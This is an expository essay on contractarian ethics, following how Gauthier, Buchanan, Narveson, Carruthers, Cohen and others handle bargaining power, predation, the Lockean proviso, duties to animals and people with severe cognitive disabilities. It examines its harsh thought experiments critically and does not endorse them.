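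The less useful Little is to Big, the less Big needs to gain from killing him. If Little can give Big only 1.1 happy days, Big will burn him for 1.2. If Little can give him nothing, Big can still make one happy day for himself, so he will burn Little for anything better than that. In each case, Big gives no weight to the fact that Little loses his whole life.

Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and how strong they are, so Big knows he will never be the one burned. The two men might have ruled out burning if neither had known which of them he would be, and Rawls uses a device of this kind. Carlsmith's story also has no third person who cares enough about Little to step in.

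The case is artificial, since few people could gain so much by killing a useful neighbour, and most who tried would have to fear the neighbour's friends. Gauthier could fairly say that his theory forbids nearly all the killing that people are tempted to do. But he wanted to ground morality in reason alone, and the objection is that his theory gives Big no reason to spare Little when Big would gain enough from the killing and has no one to fear.

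### Exploiting people who always cooperate

Little loses his protection because Big has a better use for him. A person can also lose it by being too willing to cooperate. The philosopher Peter Danielson found this in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where he tested Gauthier's dispositions as computer programs that could inspect one another before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

One of Danielson's programs cooperates with any partner that will cooperate with it, which is close to Gauthier's constrained maximiser. Another, which Danielson calls a reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only when it must to get cooperation in return. The two programs cooperate with each other, and both defect against a program that always defects. Against an unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever its partner does, the first program cooperates and gets a payoff of 2/3, while the reciprocal cooperator defects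 and gets 1.

The reciprocal cooperator exploits unconditional cooperators and does as well as its gentler rival against everyone else, so it earns more whenever the population includes any unconditional cooperators. If they make up a tenth of the population, it earns an extra 1/30 per meeting. Danielson concluded that a rational agent would be a conditional cooperator of this harsher kind. He had earlier argued for a version of the gentler strategy in games the same players repeat many times, and he thought the general question needed experiments.

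Gauthier's argument shows at most that a selfish agent should cooperate with people who would otherwise withhold their cooperation. Someone who is generous to everyone, or who cannot bring himself to retaliate, gives others no reason to reciprocate. The honest members of the population could agree to shun anyone who exploits the generous, but each of them would lose 1/3 whenever he turned away an otherwise reliable partner. They have no reason to accept that loss unless they care about the victims or expect to become victims themselves.

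### Affection among those who cooperate

Another common complaint is that Gauthier's agents do the right thing for the wrong reason. Carlsmith imagines an egoist who beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. Even if the theory condemns this because the homeless man has enough bargaining power to count, the attacker's mistake is still that he acted against a policy that serves his own interests, much like failing to save for retirement. The homeless man's pain matters only because it explains why he would have insisted on a rule against beatings.

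In a chapter called "The Liberal Individual", Gauthier replies that people naturally come to care about their partners when a cooperative arrangement works well for everyone, especially when it makes possible things they could not enjoy alone, such as playing in an orchestra. Self-interest gives them a reason to join, and affection grows once they can rely on one another. Carlsmith compares this to friendship, which should be good for both friends, though neither values it only for what he gets out of it.

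This is a plausible account of many human relationships, and it softens the complaint about motives. But it depends on human psychology, and Carlsmith warns against expecting advanced AI systems to become kindly cooperators in the same way. It also does not help those who were excluded from the start, because on this account affection grows out of cooperation, and people who can contribute nothing are never included in it.

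People love some of those whom Gauthier leaves out. Parents, for example, usually love a severely disabled child regardless of what the child will contribute. But this affection does not come from cooperation for mutual advantage, and Gauthier had good reason not to base morality on it. In a review of his book, Annette Baier credited him with seeing how a morality that depends on kinship and affection exposes people to exploitation. A mother who will look after her child whatever anyone else does is in the same position as Danielson's unconditional cooperator. Her selfish neighbours can leave all the work to her because they know she will feed the child anyway.

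## Does a ban on predation before bargaining protect the weak?

When Strong and Weak shared the gains from farming together, Strong got 12 units of food and Weak got 4. That result assumed that without an agreement, each would live on what he grew himself, 10 units for Strong and 2 for Weak. But a farmer who cares only about his own food supply has no obvious reason not to take his neighbour's harvest.

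Suppose Strong can seize Weak's 2 units with effort worth 0.5 units. Without an agreement, Strong has 10 + 2 − 0.5 = 11.5 and Weak has nothing. Farming together still yields 16, so the surplus is 4.5, and an equal split gives Strong 13.75 and Weak 2.25. Weak does the same work as before and adds as much to the harvest, yet he gets 1.75 units less. Strong doesn't have to carry out the raid, as long as both know that he would.

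Weak does much worse if the two cannot farm together, because the most they can then agree on is a truce. They have 12 units between them with a truce and 11.5 after a raid, so the truce saves only 0.5 units. If they split that equally, Strong gets 11.75 and Weak keeps 0.25 of the 2 units he grew. If no units are lost in a raid, Strong can take all 12 without a truce, so he has no reason to agree to one.

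| | No agreement (Strong, Weak) | Agreement (Strong, Weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint farming, no raids | 10, 2 | 12, 4 |
| Joint farming, raid costs 0.5 | 11.5, 0 | 13.75, 2.25 |
| Truce only, raid costs 0.5 | 11.5, 0 | 11.75, 0.25 |
| Truce only, raid is free | 12, 0 | none |

The same equal-split rule produces all these results, so a contractarian who wants to protect Weak has to say something about the disagreement point.

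### Contracts that begin from conquest

The economist James Buchanan thought a theory of contract should start from the parties' actual circumstances. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he wrote, "We start from here, from where we are," and contrasted this with starting from an idealised world whose people have a different history. In chapter 4, he imagines two people who share an island without any law. Each divides his effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing the other's. Eventually they reach a point where neither can do better by changing only his own behaviour. Buchanan calls this the natural distribution, a term he takes from his colleague Winston Bush, and uses it as the disagreement point.

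Both islanders waste effort on theft and defence, so their first contract is a partial disarmament. It limits what each may do to the other without recognising that either owns anything. Buchanan's model gives no special status to John Locke's principle that people own what they produce by their labour. The islanders may well settle on that arrangement if both prefer it to fighting, because it is simple and obvious. But an islander who lives better by stealing than he could on his own produce will refuse to respect property until the other hands over some goods.

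Where the difference in strength is very large, the strong could kill the weak, but they may prefer to let them work and seize most of what they produce. The two sides might then agree to something like slavery. The weak would produce for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive, and both sides would save the effort of fighting. Buchanan admits that this is a "somewhat tortuous" account of slavery. He includes it to show how legal rights could arise among unequal people, and because he thinks theories that assume equality are too easy to refute.

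Buchanan is mainly explaining how rights could emerge, and he doesn't claim that slaves get what they deserve. But if contractarians adopt his disagreement point, the slave's terms pass their test for moral duties.

### Gauthier's ban on taking advantage

Gauthier rejects Buchanan's baseline because he thinks a bargain must start from a position in which nobody has taken advantage of anyone else. His Lockean proviso forbids anyone from bettering his own position by worsening another's before they bargain. He adapts it from Locke's condition that a person who takes land from the commons must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

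Gauthier judges whether someone is better or worse off by comparing their position with what they could have expected if the other person had been absent. Without Weak, Strong would have 10 units, and the raid raises this to 11.5. Without Strong, Weak would have 2, and the raid leaves him with nothing. The proviso therefore forbids the raid, the disagreement point goes back to 10 and 2, and the farmers agree on 12 and 4.

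The proviso does not require Strong to help Weak or forbid Strong from ever harming Weak. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, repeats Gauthier's example of someone who dumps waste in a river and spoils it for a neighbour downstream. If they have no other dealings, the polluter does not violate the proviso, because he would be just as well off if the neighbour did not exist. Gauthier also allows people to make others worse off when this is the only way to avoid becoming worse off themselves, though they must keep the others' loss as small as they can.

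Gauthier uses a society of masters and slaves to show why rational people would insist on the proviso. The masters spend a great deal on coercion, and the slaves suffer from it. Both sides would gain if the masters gave up their whips and the slaves went on serving them willingly. But once the masters have disarmed, the freed slaves have no reason to keep serving on those terms, since they agreed to the terms only to escape the whip.

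In the farmers' case, suppose Strong again forces Weak to work and leaves him only the 2 units he needs to live, but must also spend 1 unit on a guard, so he keeps 13. The two then agree to dismiss the guard and split the unit this saves, which gives Strong 13.5 and Weak 2.5. With the guard gone, Weak can threaten to go home and grow 2 units alone, leaving Strong with 10. Weak has good reason to reopen the deal, because he could get 4 by bargaining from that position. Gauthier makes the same point about a man whose produce someone else has seized, in a passage quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009): "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

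According to Torek, Gauthier also argues that the threat to return to predation is unreal because returning would benefit nobody. This seems wrong. Both do better under the agreement than under predation, but if Weak walks away, Strong can no longer have the agreement. He can then rehire the guard and get 13, or farm alone and get 10. Buchanan's natural distribution consists only of things people find worth doing for themselves, so they would return to it.

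Gauthier's point works better against a different baseline, which Torek attributes to John Nash. In this baseline, each side makes the most effective threat it can, even one that would leave it worse off if carried out. Gauthier says rational people would not carry out such threats. Carlsmith finds this odd, because Gauthier's constrained maximisers can commit themselves to keeping promises even when they would gain by breaking them, and it is unclear why they could not commit themselves to threats too.

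Gauthier's other argument against Buchanan is more convincing. If Weak pays tribute to anyone able to rob him, he rewards people for learning to rob and can expect more robbers. So he has a selfish reason to become known for refusing coerced terms. But he can act on that reason only if nobody can force him to comply. Buchanan expects people in large groups to break their agreements, so in his theory they set up an enforcer at the start, though he admits there is no obvious way to restrain the enforcer. If an enforcer backs the contract, Weak has to serve whether he is willing or not.

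### Would Strong accept the proviso?

Gauthier holds that it is rational to accept the proviso only to the extent that people expect to benefit from cooperating. If Weak refuses to farm with anyone who robs him, Strong can get 12 by cooperating honestly or 11.5 by raiding, so he does better to leave Weak's food alone.

That result depends on how much Weak contributes. Under the proviso, Strong gets 10 plus half the surplus, so he prefers cooperating to raiding only if the surplus is more than 3. If the joint harvest falls from 16 to 14, the surplus is only 2. Strong would get 11 by cooperating and 11.5 by raiding, so he raids. The proviso was supposed to protect people before bargaining begins, but someone whose work adds too little loses both this protection and his share.

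A credible threat to burn Strong's crop would protect Weak even without a proviso against predation. Strong has a selfish reason not to rob people who can hurt him or whose help he needs, so in their case the proviso forbids only what he had reason to avoid anyway. It would make a difference to people who can neither hurt him nor give him help he needs, but he has no selfish reason to apply it to them.

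Even a useful partner may be unable to hold out for the proviso. Carlsmith objects that if the weak can commit themselves to refusing terms won by coercion, the strong can commit themselves to refusing anything less than those terms. If Strong will accept no less than 13.75, Weak gets 2.25 by giving in and nothing by holding out. If Weak will accept no less than 4, Strong gets 12 by giving in and 11.5 by holding out. Holding out therefore loses Weak 2.25 units and Strong only 0.5, so Strong can be much more stubborn. Gauthier has to show that rational people would accept Weak's commitment and reject Strong's, and Carlsmith finds no argument for this in Gauthier's book.

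*Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) discusses what Gauthier calls narrow compliance, the disposition to cooperate only on terms that are close to fair. But Strong could reliably keep any deal he makes and still drive a very hard bargain first. Other people's ability to spot a cheat gives him a reason to be reliable, but no reason to offer Weak 4 units when Weak would settle for 2.25.

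Gauthier thinks it is rational to accept unfair terms when the alternative is no deal at all. He calls this acquiescence, to distinguish it from willing compliance. *24. Morals by Agreement* gives the example of South Africa, where people could end apartheid without first undoing every act of colonialism. Acquiescence is sensible for the weaker side, but it means Strong may keep some of what he gained by coercion.

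Gauthier makes a larger concession when he grants that people with better technology can often violate the proviso and then get the others to acquiesce. He treats better technology as a kind of greater rationality because it helps people achieve their ends, and he says his argument assumes equally rational parties. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, quotes his conclusion that "Morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals." So the ban on predation holds among people of similar power and can lapse when the difference becomes large. Carlsmith reasonably objects that we would want a morality to cover dealings between people with different levels of technology, since that is where the danger of predation is greatest.

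### Where do the rights come from?

Critics also complain that the proviso is a moral rule that Gauthier has not derived from self-interest. It gives each person a right to his own body and abilities, and a right to compensation if someone takes what he has made. Gauthier admits that the parties do not bargain over the proviso: "Rights provide the starting point for, and not the outcome of, agreement." Lehning finds this odd in a book about morals by agreement and suggests that people should first agree on what rights they have, and then on how to share the gains from cooperation.

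In his second defence of the proviso, Gauthier imagines an ideal actor who wants to do as well as possible for herself but doesn't know which person in society she is. Since she might turn out to be the victim, she would forbid anyone to gain at another's expense. But Strong, like Big in Carlsmith's story, knows he will not be the victim, so the argument gives him no selfish reason to accept the proviso. Gauthier intended it to agree with his argument from self-interest, but it cannot replace that argument.

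Lehning points out that Gauthier also makes the parties more equal than they are by supposing that each has an ideally rational representative. The parties still bring unequal strength and talents to the bargain, but nobody bargains better than anyone else. Lehning considers this assumption an ad hoc way to keep the procedure fair. A person with a cognitive disability would gain most from such a representative, but a selfish opponent has no reason to give him one.

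The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson answers the charge that the proviso is smuggled in by treating it as the first thing people agree on. In his view, nobody needs a right to be left alone before the bargaining starts, because everyone has a selfish reason to give up predation if others do the same. This works well between equals. If two farmers each grow 6 units, and each can use up 0.5 units to steal 2 from the other, then when both steal, each ends up with 6 + 2 − 2 − 0.5 = 5.5. Both therefore gain from a ban, which leaves each with 6.

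For Strong and Weak, though, an agreement to stop predation has to start from a situation in which predation is still allowed. Strong gets 11.5 in that situation and would get only 10 under a simple ban. He will agree to leave Weak alone only if Weak hands over at least 1.5 of his 2 units, and if he would lose nothing by raiding, he will demand both. Narveson's answer makes the theory more consistent, since the parties now agree on the rights as well as the shares. But it brings back Buchanan's disagreement point, which the proviso was meant to replace.

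Measuring harm against the other person's absence also creates a problem. Suppose that if Weak had never existed, Strong would have farmed Weak's plot as well and grown 11.5 units in all. Weak's presence then leaves him with 1.5 units less. Torek argues that in such cases the proviso lets a person take enough of the crop to make up his loss, because he is only restoring the position he would have had alone. Strong could therefore take 1.5 of Weak's 2 units. People who would have preferred to find a country empty could use the same reasoning against its inhabitants.

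Gauthier tries to justify stronger rights to land with the story of Eve, who claims part of an island that several families have used in common. Because she can count on keeping her crop, she farms her plot intensively and needs less land than before. The others have more room and can trade with her, so everyone gains. Torek replies that Eve can count on keeping her crop only if the others stay away. If they stay away because they have a duty to, Gauthier has assumed the right he set out to prove. If they just happen to stay away, the proviso does not stop someone from taking her crop and paying her for the loss, even if she would rather not sell.

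### How better fallbacks become larger shares

Even if we could enforce the proviso, Strong would still have 10 units to fall back on and Weak only 2. The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor studied how such differences affect bargaining in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (2017), using academics of different rank as their example. In their models, members of a more powerful and a less powerful group meet to divide a resource, and each demands a share. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, each gets a fallback payoff, which is higher for the powerful group. Over time, the demands that have done well become more common within each group.

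Bruner and O'Connor found that the powerful group was more likely to get the larger share, and increasingly so as its fallback improved. In the models, people learn which demands benefit them, and no one has to make a threat or work out a rational bargain.

Suppose pairs divide 10 units, each person demands 4, 5 or 6, and at first each demand is equally common in both groups. If both fallbacks are zero, demanding 4 always succeeds and earns 4. Demanding 5 succeeds two times in three and earns 3.33 on average, while demanding 6 succeeds one time in three and earns 2 on average. Demands of 6 soon become rare, which makes it safer to demand 5. If demands spread in proportion to how much better than average they do, both groups end up demanding 5.

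If the stronger group's fallback rises to 3, its members earn 4, 4.33 and 4 from demanding 4, 5 and 6, because they lose much less when a demand fails. The weaker group's payoffs are still 4, 3.33 and 2, so most of its members learn to demand 4. Once more than twice as many of them demand 4 as demand 5, the stronger group does best by demanding 6. From the same starting mix as before, the stronger group now ends up with 6 and the weaker group with 4.

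A better fallback does not guarantee the stronger group a larger share, since a different starting mix could still lead to equal shares or even favour the weaker group. But the group with the better fallback loses less if bargaining fails, so it can ask for more. A ban on predation lowers Strong's fallback from 11.5 to 10 and raises Weak's from 0 to 2, which still leaves a difference of 8. In the small model, if the stronger group's fallback rose above 6, its members would do better without a deal than with any of the three shares, and the weaker group would have nobody to bargain with.

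## What do contractarians say we owe to animals?

Farm animals can be worth a great deal to people and still have no bargaining power. A hen in a cramped cage keeps laying eggs, so the farmer does not need to offer her better terms. Many wild and stray animals have nothing that people want.

Suppose a researcher takes a stray dog that nobody will miss and performs a painful experiment on it, knowing that nobody will ever find out. Most people would say that she wrongs the dog. Contractarians disagree about whether she does anything wrong, and some who think she does still deny that she wrongs the dog.

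### No bargain, no claims

Jan Narveson accepts that animals have no moral claims on us, because they cannot bargain or keep agreements and so we gain nothing by promising to restrain ourselves toward them. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, reports that Narveson gives animals at most an indirect status, chiefly as property. On this view, a researcher who took a neighbour's dog would wrong the neighbour, but taking a stray would wrong nobody.

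Narveson thinks that intuitions to the contrary prove little. A theory that starts from self-interest has to convince people who may care nothing about dogs, and other people's strong feelings give them no reason to care. Intuitions also have a poor record. Brian Barry's *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), a section of his *Theories of Justice*, describes how people have justified cruelty to animals and to one another by appealing to scripture, "scientific" racism and the survival of the fittest. But these mistakes gave the weak too little consideration, so they are a better reason to distrust someone who feels nothing for the dog than someone who thinks the researcher wrongs it.

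Narveson's reply also commits him to more than excluding animals. If intuitions about animals can't count against his theory, neither can the intuition that it is wrong for Big to burn Little alive for three happy days. A contractarian can accept that, but he can't then recommend his theory on the ground that it forbids most of the killing and stealing that people already think wrong.

One could instead argue that animals can make agreements. Cohen mentions an argument by C. Tucker and C. MacDonald that many animals can agree to mutual restraint, though he sees little convincing evidence for this. Barry thinks it would be anthropomorphism to treat a trained animal's good behaviour as its side of a bargain. Even if a horse's willingness to work for a kind owner counts as a bargain, the horse gets only the treatment that keeps it working, and a laboratory dog can't bargain this way because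 it has no work to withhold.

### Respecting people who love animals

In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Peter Carruthers also denies that animals have moral standing, but he tries to explain why cruelty to them is often wrong. He calls his theory contractualist because his parties choose moral rules behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents or place in society. They still choose out of self-interest, and they know that they are rational agents. Carruthers assumes that no animal is a rational agent, so the parties have no reason to give animals rights.

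In *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers first considers whether property rights could protect animals. A rule against damaging other people's belongings protects your dog from me, just as it protects your car, but it does not protect the dog from you. He finds more promise in the fact that many people care about animals. He compares an animal to a beautiful old building, whose owner may have a duty to the public not to knock it down. On this view, someone who makes an animal suffer for no good reason violates the right of animal lovers to have others take their concerns seriously.

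The comparison also explains why human needs come first. If the building is its owner's only home, he may alter it to make it habitable, however much this upsets his neighbours. On this account, animal lovers can complain only about suffering that others inflict in public, so the researcher does nothing wrong as long as she keeps the door locked. Carruthers grants that factory farming and testing detergents on animals serve trivial purposes, but he thinks "If it upsets you, don't think about it" is still an acceptable reply to people who object.

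In *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (*Between the Species*, 1994), the philosopher David Boonin-Vail replies that Carruthers's reasons support much more protection than Carruthers allows. People do think about factory farms, and the thought distresses them. Someone behind the veil doesn't know whether she will be one of these people, so she has the same reason to consider their distress as that of people who watch someone beat a dog.

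Suppose that each animal lover loses 5 units of happiness from factory farming, while everyone else gains 1 unit from cheaper meat. A person behind the veil of ignorance risks losing 5 units if she allows it, but only 1 if she forbids it. Boonin-Vail assumes that she avoids the worst outcome, so she forbids it. He argues that the same reasoning would protect private homosexual intercourse, because homosexual people would lose far more from a ban than those who disapprove lose from the practice.

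The result for animals depends on how the parties deal with risk. If they maximise their average payoff and one person in ten is an animal lover, their expected loss from factory farming is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and their expected gain is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so they would allow it. They would forbid it only if animal lovers made up more than a sixth of the population. Boonin-Vail acknowledges that some contract theorists might prefer this method, but he thinks Carruthers should not, since Carruthers offers his theory as an alternative to utilitarianism.

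Secrecy is a harder problem for Boonin-Vail, because nobody can be upset by a farm they don't know about. He replies that the contracting parties would insist on public inspection because letting companies hide what they do would be very dangerous. That is plausible for an industry, but people have much less to fear from one researcher working on a dog in a locked room. If she does break an inspection rule, that rule exists to protect people rather than the dog.

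### What cruelty shows about a person

In Carruthers's own example of secret cruelty, Astrid has left Earth forever in a rocket, taking a cat and the Mona Lisa with her. When she gets bored, she might throw darts at the painting or at the cat. Carruthers is prepared to say that she would do nothing wrong in throwing them at the painting, but he thinks it would clearly be wrong to throw them at the cat. Other people's feelings cannot explain the difference, because nobody else will ever know what she did in either case.

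In the later chapter *Contractualism and Character*, he argues that Astrid acts wrongly because she is cruel. The parties to the contract care about character because people often act on habit or impulse rather than by consulting rules. They also know that they will all need help at some point. They cannot sensibly require everyone to help every person in need, since a man who had lost his bus fare would become a millionaire if everyone gave him money. So they agree that each person should develop a general readiness to sympathise and help. Sympathy for animals is a side-effect of this disposition, and someone who lacks that sympathy has probably not developed the disposition properly.

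Boonin-Vail traces the idea back to Kant and Thomas Aquinas, and repeats a medieval story that the Athenians condemned a child for blinding crows because they thought he would one day be cruel to men. In Carruthers's version, Astrid is at fault even though she will never meet another person, because she had the same duty as everyone else to become sympathetic. She should also act for the cat's sake, without thinking about her own moral improvement.

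This account still applies behind a locked door, but whether the researcher acts wrongly depends on her motive. She is cruel if she experiments on the dog out of idle curiosity, but Carruthers excuses her if she is testing detergents for a living and reduces the dog's pain where she can do so without great sacrifice. He excuses farmhands for the same reason. He condemns a driver who hits a dog and leaves it howling by the road because stopping would make the driver late for the hairdresser.

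Boonin-Vail objects that most people who work on factory farms choose between different ways of earning a living. If a similar job is available, a worker who prefers the one that makes animals suffer has a trivial motive. Boonin-Vail also argues that Carruthers overlooks the customers. Someone who buys meat lasagne when she could have bought vegetable lasagne does it for a little extra pleasure. If she could not bear to hurt the animal herself, she is like a man too squeamish to murder his wife who hires someone else to do it. Boonin-Vail's point is that paying somebody else does not remove the buyer's indifference to the animal's suffering, though he doesn't think the two acts are equally bad.

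The commentator Robinson suggested that the parties have less to fear from people who are merely indifferent to animals than from people who are brutal to them. Boonin-Vail, in *Reply*, accepts this, but says the parties would still rather not depend on indifferent people for help. The case of the driver who was running late supports Boonin-Vail. Carruthers condemns the driver for ignoring suffering he could have relieved with little sacrifice, and most people who buy factory-farmed meat could also avoid it with little sacrifice.

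The more serious problem is that cruelty to animals may be only weakly connected to cruelty to people. Carruthers writes that a brutal butcher can be a loving parent. He thinks cruelty to pets is revealing in modern Western societies because people there treat pets almost as humans and use animals to teach children about kindness. In a society where people slowly strangle dogs to improve the taste of the meat, doing so may show nothing about a person's attitude to other people. In his essay *The Animals Issue*, which has the same title as his book, Carruthers calls this kind of criticism "culturally local".

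So if the researcher can keep her treatment of dogs entirely separate from her treatment of people, Carruthers has little to criticise. A selfish person looking for trustworthy partners would have no reason to avoid her either, since she is dangerous only to creatures that cannot retaliate. The dog suffers just as much whether or not she can keep the two separate.

### A line around the human species

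If animals have no standing because they are not rational agents, then babies and people with advanced dementia seem to have none either. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. Carruthers accepts that nobody would adopt a moral theory that allowed people to test detergents on the senile. He therefore needs a reason to include all humans that doesn't also apply to animals.

One contractarian argument for giving rights to humans who are not rational agents appeals to the danger of abuse. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or mild forgetfulness from severe dementia. If only rational agents had rights, unscrupulous people could keep moving the line until it excluded unpopular groups who are plainly rational. The parties to the contract could end up among the victims, so they give the same basic rights to all humans. They do not need to include animals to prevent this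 abuse, because the line between humans and other species is clear.

One could reply that people would be safe if they understood the theory, because they could let rights increase gradually as a child becomes more rational and still reject any attempt to exclude rational adults. Carruthers answers that most people do not think very theoretically and need simple rules.

He adds that excluding some humans would make society unstable, because people love their children whatever their abilities. A duty to respect the parents' feelings would not protect these children enough. Suppose I am trapped in a mine and your car blocks the entrance. If I would otherwise have to wait five days to get out, I am allowed to wreck the car, and you would probably see that I acted reasonably. No parent could accept a rule that allowed me to destroy a child for the same reason.

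Some societies have practised infanticide and remained stable. Carruthers replies that these societies relied on custom and religion, which can no longer settle such questions, and that most of them were close to starvation. He only needs to show that excluding some humans would be disastrous for us. This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it makes a baby's rights depend on how modern adults would behave without the rule.

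The slippery-slope argument also assumes that people cannot move the line between humans and animals. Barry remarks that a guard at Auschwitz could see his job as dealing with a "subhuman species". If Barry is right, persecutors can keep the rule that only humans have rights and deny that their victims are fully human. The danger of abuse is a reason to choose a clear line, but a rule that protected all mammals would also be fairly clear. The parties reject that rule because they want to go on using animals, and the slippery-slope argument does not justify that use.

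Norcross argues that contract theories fail to answer the argument from marginal cases and beg the question against animals. Boonin-Vail makes a narrower criticism of Carruthers, who says that babies really do have moral standing because having it just means that the parties to the contract have reason to grant it. But Carruthers also says the parties have reason to want people who act for an animal's own sake. Boonin-Vail argues that, by the same logic, animals have standing too.

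Carruthers calls the belief that animals matter for their own sake an "illusion" that comes from having the right feelings. Boonin-Vail replies that, if so, the standing of babies is also an illusion, because the parties grant it for the benefit of rational agents. He accepts that the parties may agree to fewer duties to animals than to babies, but denies that one group can have standing while the other has none.

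Carruthers could say that encouraging a feeling is different from granting a right, since parents may teach a child to be gentle with a doll without believing that the doll has any claims. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the parties should only encourage sympathy for the dog but give rights to an abandoned baby with no greater mental capacities. If the researcher used the baby in her experiment, Carruthers would say that she violated its rights even if nobody ever found out.

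### Standing granted by people who care

Andrew Cohen offers animals more than Carruthers does, because he thinks people can owe duties to some animals themselves. Drawing on Christopher Morris, Cohen distinguishes primary from secondary standing. People have primary standing because they can restrain themselves in exchange for restraint from others. They can agree to give secondary standing to beings that cannot restrain themselves in return, including infants and some animals. In Cohen's example, Jane's deal with Bob gives her a duty to his dog Rosko as well as to Bob.

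Secondary standing can vary in strength and in how many people it binds. *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen, 2016) argues that it can secure what people ordinarily call decent treatment for many animals, while still allowing some beings to have more standing than others.

Cohen's parties know who they are and what they want, so animal lovers have to persuade the others to agree. Suppose again that one animal lover loses 5 units from factory farming and each other person gains 1. If there are four others, they lose 4 units in total from a ban, and the animal lover can compensate them with 4 units of food or labour and still be better off. If there are nine others, they lose 9 units, and she would rather put up with the farms than give up that much. The bargain also favours animals that rich people care about, since a poor person may care just as deeply but have nothing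 to offer.

Cohen accepts that some animals may have too few advocates. He suggests that people may owe nothing directly to the Gila monster, a lizard, but might still forbid its destruction because its saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes. In a passage in Animals Voice's *Animal Nations*, Tom Regan makes a similar point as an objection to contractarianism, which he says protects the animals that enough people care about, such as pets, whales and baby seals. Barry agrees that human sympathy goes mainly to pets and animals like them.

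This could help the stray dog, because the agreement may cover all dogs. If enough people want to protect dogs in general, nobody has to care about this particular one. The researcher then has a duty to the dog, even when she is alone. If she is one of Gauthier's constrained maximisers, she keeps the agreement even though she could break it unnoticed. A stray rat would be much less likely to get this protection.

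Whether Rosko really has standing when his protection comes from Bob's affection depends partly on whether Bob can release Jane from her duty. If he can do so whenever he likes, as he could if she had promised not to scratch his car, she owes the duty to Bob. But if the agreement says that nobody can release her on Rosko's behalf, she owes something to Rosko for his own sake, even though Bob's affection led to the agreement. A law can likewise give someone a real right even if it passed only because enough voters felt sorry for him.

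People may also love buildings and paintings, and Carruthers warns that if strong concern for animals is enough to justify moral rules, strong feelings about dress, sex or religion should be enough too. A contractarian can answer part of this worry by pointing out that nothing goes well or badly for a painting, so people cannot owe it anything for its own sake. An animal can suffer, so it is the kind of thing that can have moral standing, though it gets that standing only if the parties agree to grant it.

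Conferred standing is real while it lasts, but animals have no claim to receive or keep it. Cohen says that the agreement's requirements can change with the parties or their circumstances. If people stopped caring about dogs, they could drop the rule without, on this theory, doing dogs an injustice. People can also lose their primary standing if they lose their bargaining power, but while they have that power they can use it to defend their standing. Rosko has no power of his own to hold Jane to the agreement.

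### What theories of mutual advantage leave out

In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Barry argues that no theory that treats morality as mutually beneficial restraint can give people direct duties not to make animals suffer. Cohen's proposal may be an exception, but it still faces the underlying objection that an animal's suffering gives the parties no reason to protect it unless some of them already care.

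Barry accepts Hume's conditions of justice as an explanation of when moral limits actually restrain people, but not as an account of what justice requires. The conditions help explain why armies have enslaved the people they defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples, and why humans treat animals as they do.

Barry also doubts that human sympathy can make up for animals' exclusion from the contract. The philosopher David Richards imagined parties to a contract who know that people generally sympathise with animals. Barry replies that sympathy varies greatly between times and places, so the claim is false and the parties cannot know it. Most of the suffering people inflict on animals today is also a by-product of "the pursuit of profit or publication", so someone can cause it every working day without being a sadist.

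The title refers to a contract that all sentient creatures negotiate on Noah's Ark without knowing their own species. Barry has no objection in principle to such a contract, but he doesn't think the thought experiment adds much. In his view, once we know that bears suffer when people set dogs on them for sport, we have grounds to condemn bear-baiting without wondering what we would want if we were bears.

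Barry doesn't need to claim that animals matter as much as people. He follows Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in holding that it is enough to give their interests almost any weight. If a researcher uses a dog to test a new shampoo, the dog's pain can outweigh what she and her customers gain even if it counts for little. Narveson could still ask what reason she has to count it at all if she doesn't care about dogs. Barry thinks morality depends on what she could defend to an impartial judge, not on what it would benefit her to agree to.

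## Can justice as reciprocity include people with severe cognitive disabilities?

Imagine a man called Tom, who is awake and can feel pain and comfort but will never communicate with anyone. He has been like this since birth. He doesn't use words, signs or gestures, and nobody can tell from his behaviour whether he recognises the people around him.

Most people with severe cognitive disabilities can do more than Tom. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* (Beaudry, 2021) cites the American Psychiatric Association's description of people with profound intellectual disabilities, who understand very little speech or gesture but express desires and emotions without words. A theory of justice might therefore include nearly all disabled people but exclude Tom.

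Gauthier, who excludes people like Tom from the scope of morality, says in a footnote to *Morals by Agreement* that the main difficulty for his theory is people with disabilities, not old people, who paid for their care by working earlier in life. He thinks that talk of helping people with disabilities to live productive lives often hides "an issue which, understandably, no one wants to face".

### Who counts as a contributor

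Farrelly (2004), in *Contemporary Political Theory*, reprints part of a 1990 essay in which the philosopher Allen Buchanan addresses this question. Buchanan uses "justice as reciprocity" for theories on which a person has a right to social resources only if he contributes, or could contribute, to the cooperative surplus. In Hume's version, the right depends instead on the power to harm others. Buchanan calls the capacities to contribute and to harm "strategic" because a person can use them to influence people who care only about themselves. He contrasts these theories with subject-centred justice, which bases a person's rights on his needs or nonstrategic capacities, so that someone with nothing to offer others can still have rights.

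Gauthier starts from self-interest, but some believers in reciprocity start from fairness. They think people who benefit from one another's work should make a return for it. This version is less cynical, but it still implies that the others owe Tom nothing, because he does no work.

Allen Buchanan accepts that people who make something together may have a special claim to it. Two business partners can keep their profits without denying that a stranger has a right to be fed. But under justice as reciprocity, only contributors have any claim to resources. Buchanan points out that if the theory covers all moral rights, as Gauthier's does, researchers would violate nobody's rights by shooting someone like Tom to see what different bullets do to human tissue.

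He also objects that a person's ability to contribute depends on how other people have organised the work. Someone with a mild intellectual disability and dyslexia may be unable to manage in a society that relies on written contracts and instructions, but might have no serious handicap among hunter-gatherers.

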